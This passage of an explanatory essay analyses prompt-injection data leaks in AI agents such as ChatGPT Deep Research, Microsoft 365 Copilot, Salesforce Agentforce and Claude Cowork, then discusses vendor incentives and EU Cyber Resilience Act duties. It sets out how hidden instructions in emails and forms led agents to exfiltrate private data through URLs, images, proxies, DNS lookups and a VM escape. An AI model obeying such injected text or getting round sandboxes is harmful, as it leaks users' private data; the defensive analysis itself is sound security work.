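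The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* gives the dates of the report and the fix, and adds that OpenAI marked the leak as resolved on 3 September.

Radware then looked for a way around the fix. ChatGPT would no longer add data to a web address, but it would still open addresses exactly as it found them. In the follow-up attack, ZombieAgent, Radware supplied a set of complete addresses, each representing one character. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the private data in the attacker's log.

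ZombieAgent therefore got around the earlier fix. OpenAI had blocked one way of putting data into a request, but ChatGPT could still send requests to the attacker's site. Repeating the original email would have shown no leak, and neither would changing the entry point if the new instructions still asked ChatGPT to add data to a web address. To find the weakness, a tester had to test whether ChatGPT could contact an unknown site at all.

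### Microsoft Copilot: the same kind of exit, three times

Several Microsoft products share the Copilot name, and a fix in one doesn't necessarily affect another. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for office work, can read an employee's email, files and chats. The EchoLeak attack began with an email that the employee never had to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot found the email while searching for relevant material and followed the instructions inside.

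The attack used an image to send the data out. Copilot's web page could load images only from approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's own. One of these belonged to Teams, Microsoft's chat application, and would fetch a page from any other address it was given. The browser contacted Teams, as the rules allowed, and Teams passed the stolen data to the attacker's server. Ravia published the full list of approved addresses, which included Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

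A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described how data could leave through Bing. Bing's image search also fetches pictures from addresses it receives, so it could forward data as Teams had. This attack instead began when the victim clicked a link that put instructions into Copilot's search box. It also relied on Microsoft's mistake of making risky output harmless only after Copilot had finished its answer, by which time the browser had loaded the image.

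SearchLeak was a new flaw, but it let data out by the same kind of route as EchoLeak. Anyone who had checked in 2025 which addresses on the published list would forward a request could have asked whether Bing would.

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, which includes the team that found EchoLeak, published three more leaks under the name ReLeak. Simonovich (2026) describes all three in *ReLeak* as "zero-click", meaning that the victim didn't have to open or click anything. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that each began with an unread email and got past Microsoft's protection against injected instructions. EchoLeak had also got past that protection.

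One of the three again put the data in an image address and used Bing to pass it on, as Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) also explains. Cato reported it at least six weeks after Varonis had announced that SearchLeak was fixed, so data could still leave through Bing, or could again. The published accounts don't establish whether both attacks used the same Bing feature. Microsoft may have fixed SearchLeak without closing the route through Bing, since that attack needed three weaknesses and repairing any one of them would have stopped it. This is the most likely explanation, but it is an inference from the dates and the route.

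The other two ReLeak attacks used exits that came with newer features. In one, Copilot saved an Office document or PDF containing a link full of private data, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. In the other, Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server, although the code ran in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) concludes that a documented block may not hold in practice. Neither attack defeated the EchoLeak fix, which concerned images. When a vendor gives an agent a new ability, the tester has to add it to the list of exits and try the old email attack through it.

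Microsoft fixed all three vulnerabilities on its servers. When Cato published, two of the three CVE records were still marked "reserved", meaning they had identifiers but no descriptions. A customer who relied only on the CVE catalogue would have learned almost nothing about those two vulnerabilities.

ShareLeak and CoSnitch affected other products. ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. An attacker typed instructions into the comment box of a public form, and the agent emailed customer records to the attacker through Outlook. Claw Times says Microsoft's patch didn't hold, but its evidence comes from Capsule Security's original research, in which Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request and the data left anyway. Without a test dated after 15 January 2026, there is no good reason to conclude that the fix failed.

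CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Varonis learned how to build the attack by asking Copilot why it refused things. One click on a link could then send out data from connected accounts such as Gmail. According to breached.company, the fix came on 18 August 2026 and business versions weren't affected. Varonis had used links of this kind against the consumer Copilot before, but nothing published establishes that CoSnitch bypassed a particular fix. Microsoft hasn't disclosed what it changed, so an outside tester can't tell from the announcement whether it blocked the route the data took out.

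### Salesforce Agentforce: one control, two ways past it

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building agents that work with a company's customer records. After the security firm Noma Labs disclosed ForcedLeak in September 2025, Salesforce limited the web addresses Agentforce could use to an allowlist called Trusted URLs.

The next leak, PipeLeak, used email instead of a web address. Capsule Security put instructions into a public sales enquiry form, and the agent that processed the enquiry emailed customer records to the attacker. Trusted URLs worked as designed, but it didn't control email. A tester who followed the ForcedLeak report but changed how the data got out would have tried email next.

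Salesforce responded that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", wording that suggests it blocked only the reported example. It also made agents ask a person to confirm before they act through email, and turned that setting on by default. Confirmation covers more than Capsule's scenario, but it works only if the person notices that something is wrong.

SalesBleed did defeat Trusted URLs, which should have removed an unapproved address from the agent's output. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the security firm Zenity also began with the public enquiry form. Zenity's instructions made the agent put company names and deal sizes into a link or image, and Zenity sent the data out in domain-name lookups. Salesforce has fixed the bypass.

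Salesforce can't close the enquiry form to strangers, because the form exists to collect messages from them. A retest of Agentforce should therefore start with an instruction in that form and a canary in the customer records, then try to leak the canary through links, images, email and domain-name lookups in turn. Testers should do this with the email confirmation switched on and again with it off.

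## Why vendors release products with known leaks

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026, eleven weeks after Rehberger reported the Files API leak in Claude's code sandbox. Google released Antigravity with two leaks that Rehberger had already publicly reported in Windsurf. Outsiders rarely learn how vendors make these decisions, but vendors do give reasons when they reply to researchers or write about their products. Most of these reasons are partly right, and their strength depends on the leak.

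### The behaviour is intended

An agent product is useful because it can take actions that would be harmful if a stranger controlled the product. The ability to send email isn't a flaw in an email assistant, and a vendor that treated every powerful feature as a flaw couldn't offer a useful product.

Anthropic gave this answer about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard it created for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent a tool, such as a search of a customer database. Some servers run on the user's own computer, and the agent product starts them by running a command stored in its settings. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a critical flaw because the official software kits for MCP run any command they receive. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* explains that the command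 runs even if it doesn't start an MCP server, because the check comes afterwards. An outsider who can change the settings can therefore run programs with the user's access and send out files and passwords. The outsider might change them, for instance, through a web page left open to the internet or by injecting instructions into a coding agent.

OX Security ran commands on six live platforms this way. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, although it found just over 7,000 open to the internet. The makers had patched three of the ten product flaws that OX Security listed.

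OX Security says it repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the software kits, and that Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". flyingpenguin quotes a longer reply, in which Anthropic says the design "does represent a secure default". According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the "secure default" description comes from OX Security, and Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected". Google and Cursor also declined to treat the behaviour as an urgent flaw in their own products. Cursor pointed out that the user has to accept any change to the settings.

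The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives the fullest argument for the design. A malicious local server can already run any code because somebody chose to run the server, so the software kit doesn't protect the computer against it. Anyone who wants that protection has to build it. The policy still accepts reports of sandbox escapes and of flaws an attacker can reach remotely. The project also requires products that set up local servers in one click to show the user the exact command and get consent before running it.

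According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic now advises caution with local servers and leaves developers responsible for securing their code. OX Security replied that "Developers are not security engineers." For example, the makers of Flowise, a tool for building agents, had allowed only certain commands and stripped out special characters, but OX Security got past the filter in one step by using an option of a permitted command.

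The Flowise case supports the complaint about developers, but it also weakens OX Security's proposal to put a list of permitted commands in the official kits, because that list could fail the way Flowise's did. OX Security also proposes a setting that developers must switch on before their product can run a command assembled from changing input. This proposal is better because the feature would stay available and nobody would enable the dangerous version by accident. Some existing products would stop working until their developers switched the setting on.

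Anthropic is right that the feature is meant to start programs, but it isn't meant to let a stranger choose which program. The maintainers of the kits can make that mistake rarer in thousands of products at once, while each developer can prevent it in only one. Both critics stand to gain from their criticism, since OX Security sells protection against such flaws and flyingpenguin's author promotes a rival tool. The Model Context Protocol project still lists isolating local servers as work for one of its groups, so the design may change.

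The same distinction helps with other leaks. A vendor may well intend an agent to load images or upload files, but it probably didn't intend to let an outsider choose what the agent sends and who receives it.

### The flaw belongs to the model

A security team can reasonably say that it has nothing to patch when a model behaves badly. Other people are responsible for retraining the model, and a programme that pays researchers to report software flaws could receive more reports of strange answers than it can handle. These are good reasons to send reports of rude replies or wrong facts to another department.

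When an agent leaks data, the model has made a mistake, but the product has also given the data a way out. The Files API report was first closed as a model safety issue, but Anthropic reversed that decision within five days.

Some vendors define scope in nearly the opposite way. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a writer whose company had reported flaws in several AI tools says vendors almost always replied that they were responsible for the model itself, but that prompt injection, browser flaws and user error were out of scope. A leak that starts with injected text and sends data out through a browser could be out of scope under either policy, depending on which half the vendor considers.

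The article proposes that vendors and customers split responsibility, as cloud computing companies and their customers do. For assistants that accept outside tools, the vendor would enforce the sandbox and permissions, and the customer would vet extensions and manage connections. The article is an opinion piece that names no vendors, so its claim about vendors' replies is hard to check. But the proposed split is sensible because it gives each job to the party that can do it; a customer can't rewrite a vendor's proxy, for example.

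### No complete fix exists

Anthropic says that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective", so a vendor that waited for a complete fix for prompt injection might never release its product.

That is a good argument for releasing a product whose model can still be fooled, but not for leaving open a particular way for data to leak when the vendor knows how to close it. After Anthropic fixed the Files API leak in Cowork, a malicious document could still fool the model, but the model could no longer upload the user's files with an attacker's key. Notion had dismissed a report about images, but released a fix the day after PromptArmor published its findings.

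A vendor can block many leak routes at once, including ones nobody has thought of, by denying network access by default. On macOS and Linux, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that does this, allowing access only where someone permits it. The protection depends on the sandbox enforcing the rule properly and on the permitted addresses being safe. A vendor without such a sandbox could argue that closing one route achieves little because researchers will find another. Microsoft's experience with Copilot gives this argument some support, since data later left through generated files and through code.

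When a vendor says a leak has no fix, a buyer should ask how the data got out and what stops the vendor from closing that route.

### Closing the exit would remove a feature

Removing Anthropic's own address from the allowlist would have stopped the Files API leak, but it would also have stopped Cowork from working. Similarly, a sales assistant has to write to customers, and a research assistant has to open unfamiliar websites. If customers want a feature enough, they may switch off any protection that blocks it, and the vendor will have lost sales without preventing leaks.

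Vendors rarely have to choose between leaving a leak open and removing the feature. The fix to Cowork, for example, kept the address available but blocked other people's keys. Another option is to limit what the agent can do with data. Anthropic points out that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one that can change the live system. Read-only access reduces the risk of damage, but the agent can still leak what it reads, so limiting which records it can read is more useful against leaks.

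A tighter sandbox can make a product more pleasant to use. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe. Anthropic also offers a preconfigured container, an isolated workspace whose restrictions allow Claude Code to run unattended.

This leaves a few cases where the vendor is right. If customers need an agent that reads strangers' email, consults confidential files and writes to anyone, no setting will make it safe without limiting one of those abilities. The vendor can offer the feature with access to less data, or accept the risk and tell customers about it.

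### Users were warned and can watch

Warnings can be specific and honest. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* warns the university's users that hidden instructions may take over a task, and advises them to keep financial records and passwords out of any folder Claude can access. An adult who connects the payroll folder anyway has accepted some of the risk. The vendor can also have the agent ask before it acts, so that the person who knows the task best decides.

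Asking users for approval works poorly in practice, but the 93% approval rate that Anthropic found among Claude Code's users doesn't prove this, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were hostile, a user who refused only the hostile ones would still approve 99.9%. Judging how well approval protects against leaks would require the approval rate for hostile requests alone, which Anthropic doesn't give.

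Anthropic also observed that the more approval requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. The problem appeared within weeks of launch. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, someone who answers 50 a day will see a hostile one about once every 20 working days, usually after hundreds of harmless ones. Experienced users approved requests automatically about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they supervised the work as a whole rather than each step. But to interrupt a leak, the user has to notice it before the data has gone, and a single request may be enough to send the data.

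Many users can't judge an approval request even when they read it. Claude Code's users are mostly developers who understand shell commands, but Cowork's are office workers, and Anthropic concluded that they shouldn't have to understand them. When Antigravity asked a user to approve a "visual debug token", it didn't show the command or the destination, so even an expert would have had little basis for judging the request.

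Sometimes the request for the user's approval comes too late, or not at all. By January 2026, researchers had reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code in a downloaded project run before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings. PromptArmor's attack on Cowork triggered no request for approval.

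A company's security staff may also be unable to watch the agent, because the virtual machine that contains Cowork shuts out the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Letting software approve the agent's actions helps only partly. Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task.

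User approval is most likely to work when requests are rare, come before the agent sends any data, and show both the data and the recipient in words the user understands. A vendor that relies on user approval should measure how many hostile requests its users refuse.

### The product is a preview

A preview lets a vendor find problems in real use that no test bench contains. People who sign up early often enjoy trying unfinished software, and they know from the preview label what they are getting. If every product had to be finished before anyone used it, vendors would find some leaks later, when more customers were at risk.

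Calling a product a preview is a good defence for flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about, but a much weaker one for a known leak, because the vendor learns nothing by leaving it unfixed. The label also doesn't limit the data the product can reach. Within four days of launching Cowork as a preview, Anthropic was offering it to subscribers on its $20 plan. A loan file in a connected folder was as confidential then as it would be after the preview.

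A vendor that wants to learn from a preview can invite a small group, ask them to use invented data, or leave out the affected feature. Anthropic advises customers to try unfamiliar outside tools on fake data first, which also suits a vendor's own preview. If the vendor releases the product with a known leak, it should describe the leak in the announcement, because a clerk who reads only "Early release, use with care" won't know to keep the payroll file out of the agent's folder.

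### Another party controls the faulty part

Agent products include models, editors, operating systems and messaging apps made by others. The vendor often can't fix flaws in these components, and may learn of them at the same time as everyone else. A report about such a flaw may need to go to the component's maker instead.

SharedRoot, an attack on Cowork that researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed on 23 July 2026, is a disputed case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the researchers connected one folder and sent a short message, and the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without asking for permission. It could reach login keys and cloud credentials.

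The agent first used a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system inside Cowork's virtual machine. This gave it root access, meaning full control of that machine. It then went through a connection to the Mac's files that Anthropic had meant only root to use. Accomplish AI said the flaw had exposed roughly 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on Macs.

Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", which usually means a vendor has noted a report but doesn't plan a fix in response. Some facts support this decision. The kernel flaw was in Linux, not in code that Anthropic wrote. The next version of Cowork ran the agent in the cloud by default, which avoids this route onto the Mac. SOCRadar found no confirmed case of criminals using the attack, and it describes the researchers' further recommendations as defence in depth, meaning extra layers of protection.

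The researchers have the stronger case. The kernel flaw gave the agent control of the virtual machine, but the shared connection let it reach the Mac, and that connection was part of Cowork's design. In May, Anthropic had written that the virtual machine had access to the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". SharedRoot showed that this wasn't true once an agent had gained root access, which is a good reason to treat the reported problem as a flaw in the product.

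The new default also didn't protect people who chose to run Cowork locally. The Next Web reported in July that they remained exposed unless they changed how the virtual machine handled user permissions and shared files. Few office workers could make those changes, and Anthropic used a virtual machine because office workers shouldn't need technical skill to stay safe.

SharedRoot let the agent read files that the user had never connected, so following the advice to keep sensitive files out of the connected folder no longer protected them. An attacker would still need a way to send the data out.

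A vendor can usually address a leak in a component it doesn't own by installing an updated version, giving the component less access, or switching off the feature that depends on it. Vendors could also copy a practice from the MCP project's policy, whose maintainers respond to a report about one software kit by checking whether the others have the same flaw and trying to release the fixes together.

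### There are more reports than engineers

AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's models search other organisations' software for vulnerabilities. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). The maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched 629 vulnerabilities, about 12% of those reported. Earlier, five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 projects in Anthropic's public ledger.

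Some of the reports are also wrong, and engineers have to read them to find out which. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings to maintainers without that check. VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate entries in the ledger than fixed ones. It also cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data transfer program. Of five findings the curl project received, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

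These numbers come from open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Companies that sell agent products can hire people, and large software companies have increased their output of patches. Anthropic reports that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. The patch figures don't measure how long agent vendors take to fix leaks, but they show that a company has some control over its backlog.

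A backlog can justify fixing a minor flaw late, but not fixing a payroll leak after a bug that crashes the settings page, or closing a valid report to shorten the queue. It's also a poor reason to release a new product with a known leak, because customers don't yet depend on that product as they do on an existing one.

### What a vendor gains by releasing first

A vendor that could fix a leak before release may still make more money by fixing it afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges the commercial pressure, arguing that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, the losses from not deploying them grow until adoption is the better choice, as long as vendors can make the products safe.

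Vendors release products with known leaks partly because buyers can't judge how secure a product is. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave the market and the average car gets worse. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the idea to security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). If buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, they won't pay extra for it, and a vendor that spends more on security has trouble recovering the money.

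When the clerk's company compares two office assistants, for example, it can see in a demonstration how well each one summarises a price list, but not whether a proxy checks whose account receives an upload. A vendor that spent three months on that proxy will release its product later and may charge more for it, and the company will see nothing that justifies the delay or the higher price.

Vendors have even less reason to delay a release when they can patch the product afterwards. *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), by the economists Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, models a software company that chooses when to release and how much to invest in repairs afterwards. In the model, longer testing removes more bugs but delays sales, and a patch costs about the same to develop however many customers install it. A company with a larger market therefore spends less per customer on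 the patch, so it releases earlier, with more bugs, and repairs them later. A car maker doesn't have the same incentive, because it pays for every car it recalls.

The assumption that vendors can patch products after release fits hosted agents even better than the software of 2006, because a vendor can update every customer at once by fixing its own servers. But a patch works less well for a leak than for a crash, because the attacker still has any data, such as salaries, that leaked before the patch.

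### A simple model of the release decision

How much of the damage the vendor pays for therefore matters a great deal. As an illustration, suppose a vendor gains G by releasing now instead of waiting for the fix. Releasing now also adds C to the cost of the fix, and it causes customers expected losses of L, of which the vendor bears a share s. Releasing now pays if

G > C + sL.

Suppose a vendor gains G = 2 million by releasing now, fixing the leak after release costs an extra C = 0.3 million, and the leak causes losses of L = 10 million. If the vendor bears 5% of the losses, releasing now costs it 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 million, which is less than it gains, so it releases. If it bears 50%, releasing now costs it 0.3 + 5 = 5.3 million, so it waits. The vendor releases now only if its share of the losses, s, is below (G − C)/L, which is 17%. The total cost of releasing now is 10.3 million, whatever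 share the vendor bears.

Anderson gives an example of this effect. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain the burden of proof was on the customer. British banks grew careless and eventually suffered a wave of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

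A vendor may bear only a small share of the expected loss even when it is liable for all of it. Suppose the expected loss of 10 million comes from a one-in-20 chance of losing 200 million, and the vendor is a start-up worth 3 million. It can lose at most that 3 million, so its own expected loss is at most 0.15 million, or 1.5% of the total.

The formula leaves out the cost of damage to the vendor's reputation, and competition can raise G. The table uses invented figures, again in millions, to show how either could reverse the decision.

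| Situation | Gain from releasing now | Cost to the vendor | Vendor's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor bears 5% of losses | 2.0 | 0.8 | Release |
| Same, plus 1.5 in sales lost to a bad reputation | 2.0 | 2.3 | Wait |
| Vendor bears 50% of losses | 2.0 | 5.3 | Wait |
| Same, with a rival about to take the market | 6.0 | 5.3 | Release |

Concern for its reputation gives a vendor reason to fix a leak only if customers can find out about the leak and switch to another product. Many leaks leave no trace that a customer would notice, so a vendor's reputation depends heavily on researchers who publish. Customers who have connected their email, files and calendars to one assistant may also find it tedious to switch, which makes early customers more valuable and pushes vendors to release sooner. If buyers could compare leaks as easily as prices, competition would have the opposite effect,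 because a vendor could win customers by fixing leaks.

### When early release is better for customers

Waiting also hurts customers, who go without a useful product for some months. The formula leaves out what those months are worth to them. Arora, Caulkins and Telang found that a company with no competitors may release later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

In the example with s at 5%, customers bear 9.5 million of the losses. Early release leaves them better off as a group only if the value of using the product sooner, minus what they pay for it, exceeds that amount. It could easily do so for a tool that reads public web pages and drafts text, because a leak would reveal little. It may also do so if customers' alternative is worse, such as employees pasting company documents into personal chatbot accounts.

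Only a very large gain would justify releasing an assistant that has access to payroll and is known to leak data, and the people at risk might not share in that gain. The company gets its summaries sooner, but the employees whose salaries leak never chose the product and may not know it exists.

The vendor can often reduce the expected losses, L, without delaying the release. Suppose it launches the assistant without access to payroll and health records until it has closed the exit, which cuts L from 10 million to 1 million. If the vendor bears 5% of the losses, customers bear 0.95 million, and most of them get the product they wanted. Even a vendor that bore half the losses would now pay only 0.8 million for releasing early, and would no longer have a reason to wait.

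## When the law requires a vendor to fix a leak

A vendor that bears only a small share of its customers' losses may gain more by releasing a product with a known leak than by waiting for the fix. A law can change that by banning the release or making the vendor pay for more of the damage. The European Union will ban such releases from 11 December 2027, but mainly for software that customers install. The United States has no general rule of this kind, and the United Kingdom's binding product rules cover connected devices but not most office software.

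### The EU ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The ban comes from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that can connect to a device or network. It places responsibility on the manufacturer, which is the company that markets the product under its own name. For an AI agent product, the manufacturer is the vendor, even if another company supplies the model.

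Before launch, the vendor must assess the product's security risks and, on that basis, make the product available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't depend on what the designers intended, so a leak can still be a vulnerability even if the vendor calls it expected behaviour.

A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give the example of a smartphone whose password check fails only if an attacker takes the phone apart and aims a laser at it. The maker may conclude that nobody could reasonably do this. Relevant facts include whether the product ever runs the faulty code, what access the attacker needs, and whether other controls already prevent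 the attack. A leak that starts with an email is much easier to exploit than the laser flaw, because the attacker needs only an employee's address.

The rule is better read as applying to the whole product, not the model alone. Otherwise it could seem to ban every agent, since hidden instructions are known to fool language models. If the model can be fooled but the sandbox stops the payroll file from leaving, the product already prevents the leak. If nothing else blocks the file and the vendor relies on the model to refuse, compliance is harder to argue, since an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. No court has yet decided how low an attack success rate would have to be before a leak stopped counting as exploitable.

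The Act doesn't define "known". The European Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026, after a draft in March. The draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats a vulnerability as known if it appears in a prominent public database, such as the CVE list. It can also become known through a researcher's private report to the vendor, the vendor's own tests, or prominent coverage in reliable media, including specialist security publications. The vendor then has a limited time to check whether the report is true and applies to its product.

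Under that test, Rehberger's private report would have made the Files API leak known to Anthropic even though the report was closed an hour later. Antigravity is less certain because the published reports were about Windsurf. But Google had based Antigravity on Windsurf's code, so it would have had good reason to check whether the leaks were still there. A vendor also can't safely skip testing to avoid learning about leaks, because the Act separately requires a risk assessment and care in choosing components.

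The ban leaves the vendor some judgement. According to the draft, a vendor that learns of a flaw shortly before launch decides whether the product is still safe to release, based on how severe the flaw is, how easily someone could exploit it and what harm would follow. But according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, the vendor must judge the remaining risk against an appropriate level of security, regardless of its costs, commercial strategy or own tolerance for risk. If no available measure reduces the risk enough, the vendor may have to change the product's design, features or intended purpose, for example by launching an office assistant without access to payroll.

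This weakens several reasons vendors give for releasing products with known leaks. A long queue of other bugs, a rival's launch date or a general warning to users does not excuse a serious leak. The security consultancy Schutzwerk, in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), reads the guidance as ruling out vague disclaimers that pass an unresolved design problem to the customer. A vendor can still assume its product will run in a protected environment if it documents the assumption and customers can realistically provide that environment.

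The product must also have secure default settings, based on the risk assessment. For example, a vendor that ships an agent with link previews switched on would have to justify that choice, even if an administrator could turn them off. The Act allows an exception for a product tailored to one business customer, if the vendor and customer have explicitly agreed to different terms.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce these rules. The maximum fine for breaking the main security requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the earlier example, the vendor that bore 5% of its customers' losses gained 1.2 million by releasing early. If that figure is in euros, the gain would no longer justify early release once the vendor put its chance of a €15 million fine above 8%. Authorities may impose much less than the maximum, so the deterrent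 will depend on how they enforce the rules.

The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says market surveillance authorities will probably consult the guidance to interpret the rules consistently.

### Fixing flaws after launch

The ban applies when a vendor places a product on the market. Under the draft guidance, software supplied online is placed on the market on the day the vendor first offers the finished version in the EU. If one customer buys version 1.0.0 on its release day, 1 January 2028, and another buys it two weeks later, both copies count as placed on the market on 1 January. A leak discovered on 10 January therefore doesn't make the launch unlawful.

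The Act requires the vendor to address vulnerabilities "without delay", in proportion to the risk, during the product's support period. That period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The Act sets no number of days for a fix, so the 90 days common in coordinated disclosure have no special legal status.

The vendor doesn't have to patch every flaw. In one example from the FAQs, a remote attacker could take over a smart home hub, and its maker may have to issue a patch immediately. In another, a Wi-Fi router contains a flawed software library it never uses, and its maker may be able to record the flaw and remove the library in the next regular release. A remedy can also be a workaround or instructions for switching off a feature. If an office assistant leaks files through its web-fetch tool, the vendor could disable the tool while it works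 on a permanent fix.

Vendors will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point where users can report flaws. The contact point can't consist only of automated tools. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of the AI vendors they studied. Any of these vendors that sell products covered by the Act will have to create one.

Vendors also have to keep testing. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance expects them to review whether new threats or vulnerabilities require changes to their tests. Repeating the same injection attacks every month would not be enough if researchers had since published a new way for data to leak.

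If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the vendor must fix or mitigate it in its own product and report it to the component's maker. The vendor can skip the report if it can confirm that the maker already knows about the flaw. For example, the makers of Cursor and Windsurf wouldn't need to tell Chromium's developers about a flaw that those developers had already fixed, but they would have to address it in their own editors.

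The launch ban applies again if an update counts as a "substantial modification", because the law then treats the modified product as new. An update can count if it changes the product's intended purpose or increases its security risk in a way the original assessment didn't foresee. Addleshaw Goddard gives new data flows and new interfaces that outsiders can reach as examples, so adding an email connector or a tool for running code to an existing agent could qualify. Replacing the model might also qualify if the new one is easier to fool, but fixing a leak usually wouldn't.

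A vendor that knows its product breaks the security requirements must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Correcting a hosted back end may take one change on the vendor's servers, while correcting an installed program also requires getting the update to its users.

### Reporting attacks since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, vendors have had to notify the authorities when they learn that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in their product. The duty applies only if there is reliable evidence of the attack. A published demonstration isn't enough on its own, so PromptArmor's demonstrations on its own test accounts would not have triggered the duty.

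The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting sets out three deadlines. Once a vendor becomes aware of an attack, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available, so this deadline doesn't require the vendor to produce one.

Severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification. An incident can be severe because it compromises the confidentiality of sensitive data, even if the vendor hasn't traced it to a vulnerability.

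The vendor submits its reports through a single online platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The vendor must also inform affected users, and the response team may inform them if the vendor is too slow. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report.

The 24 hours start when the vendor's initial assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that someone has exploited the flaw in its product. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide, the reporting platform opened without a field for when a vendor became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Vendors therefore need their own records to prove they reported on time.

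The larger problem is that a vendor may never learn of an attack, because a leak can look like normal traffic in the logs. The Act doesn't require vendors to report leaks that no one has noticed.

A researcher or customer can voluntarily report a vulnerability or an attack to a national response team or ENISA. If the report concerns a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the response team must inform the vendor without undue delay. A tester can therefore take a valid report to one of these bodies after the vendor has closed it. The tester can't yet use the Act to force a fix, because the duty to repair flaws doesn't start until December 2027.

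### Software the Act leaves out

Many AI agents run on the vendor's servers, and the Act usually doesn't cover software that people only access remotely. According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the final guidance the Act covers an app installed on a phone but not a web application opened only in a browser. The Act also covers browser extensions because they run on the user's device.

An installed product is still covered by the Act if the vendor moves most of its work to the cloud. The cloud service counts as part of the product if the vendor developed it, or had it developed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Schutzwerk notes that this applies even if the vendor's software runs on rented servers. If the vendor uses another company's general storage service, that service is normally a dependency whose risks the vendor must assess. The same probably applies to a model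 the vendor rents from an independent supplier.

Providers of hosted services may have duties under a different EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, which requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to manage their security risks. Those duties cover how a provider runs its systems, including how it handles vulnerabilities. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive doesn't ban launching a product with a known exploitable flaw.

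Free open-source software is also outside the main rules if its maker doesn't make money from it. Some organisations that support such software have lighter duties. The official software kits for MCP are free, so the Act may not require their maintainers to add the safer default that OX Security wanted. A company that sells an agent built with one of those kits would still have to make sure the kit didn't compromise its product.

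Vendors may supply unfinished software that doesn't comply with the Act, but only for testing and a limited period. A visible sign must state that the software doesn't comply and won't be available for any other purpose. Under the Act's introductory text, the vendor should also assess the risks first and meet the security requirements as far as possible. Calling a product a "research preview" doesn't satisfy these conditions by itself.

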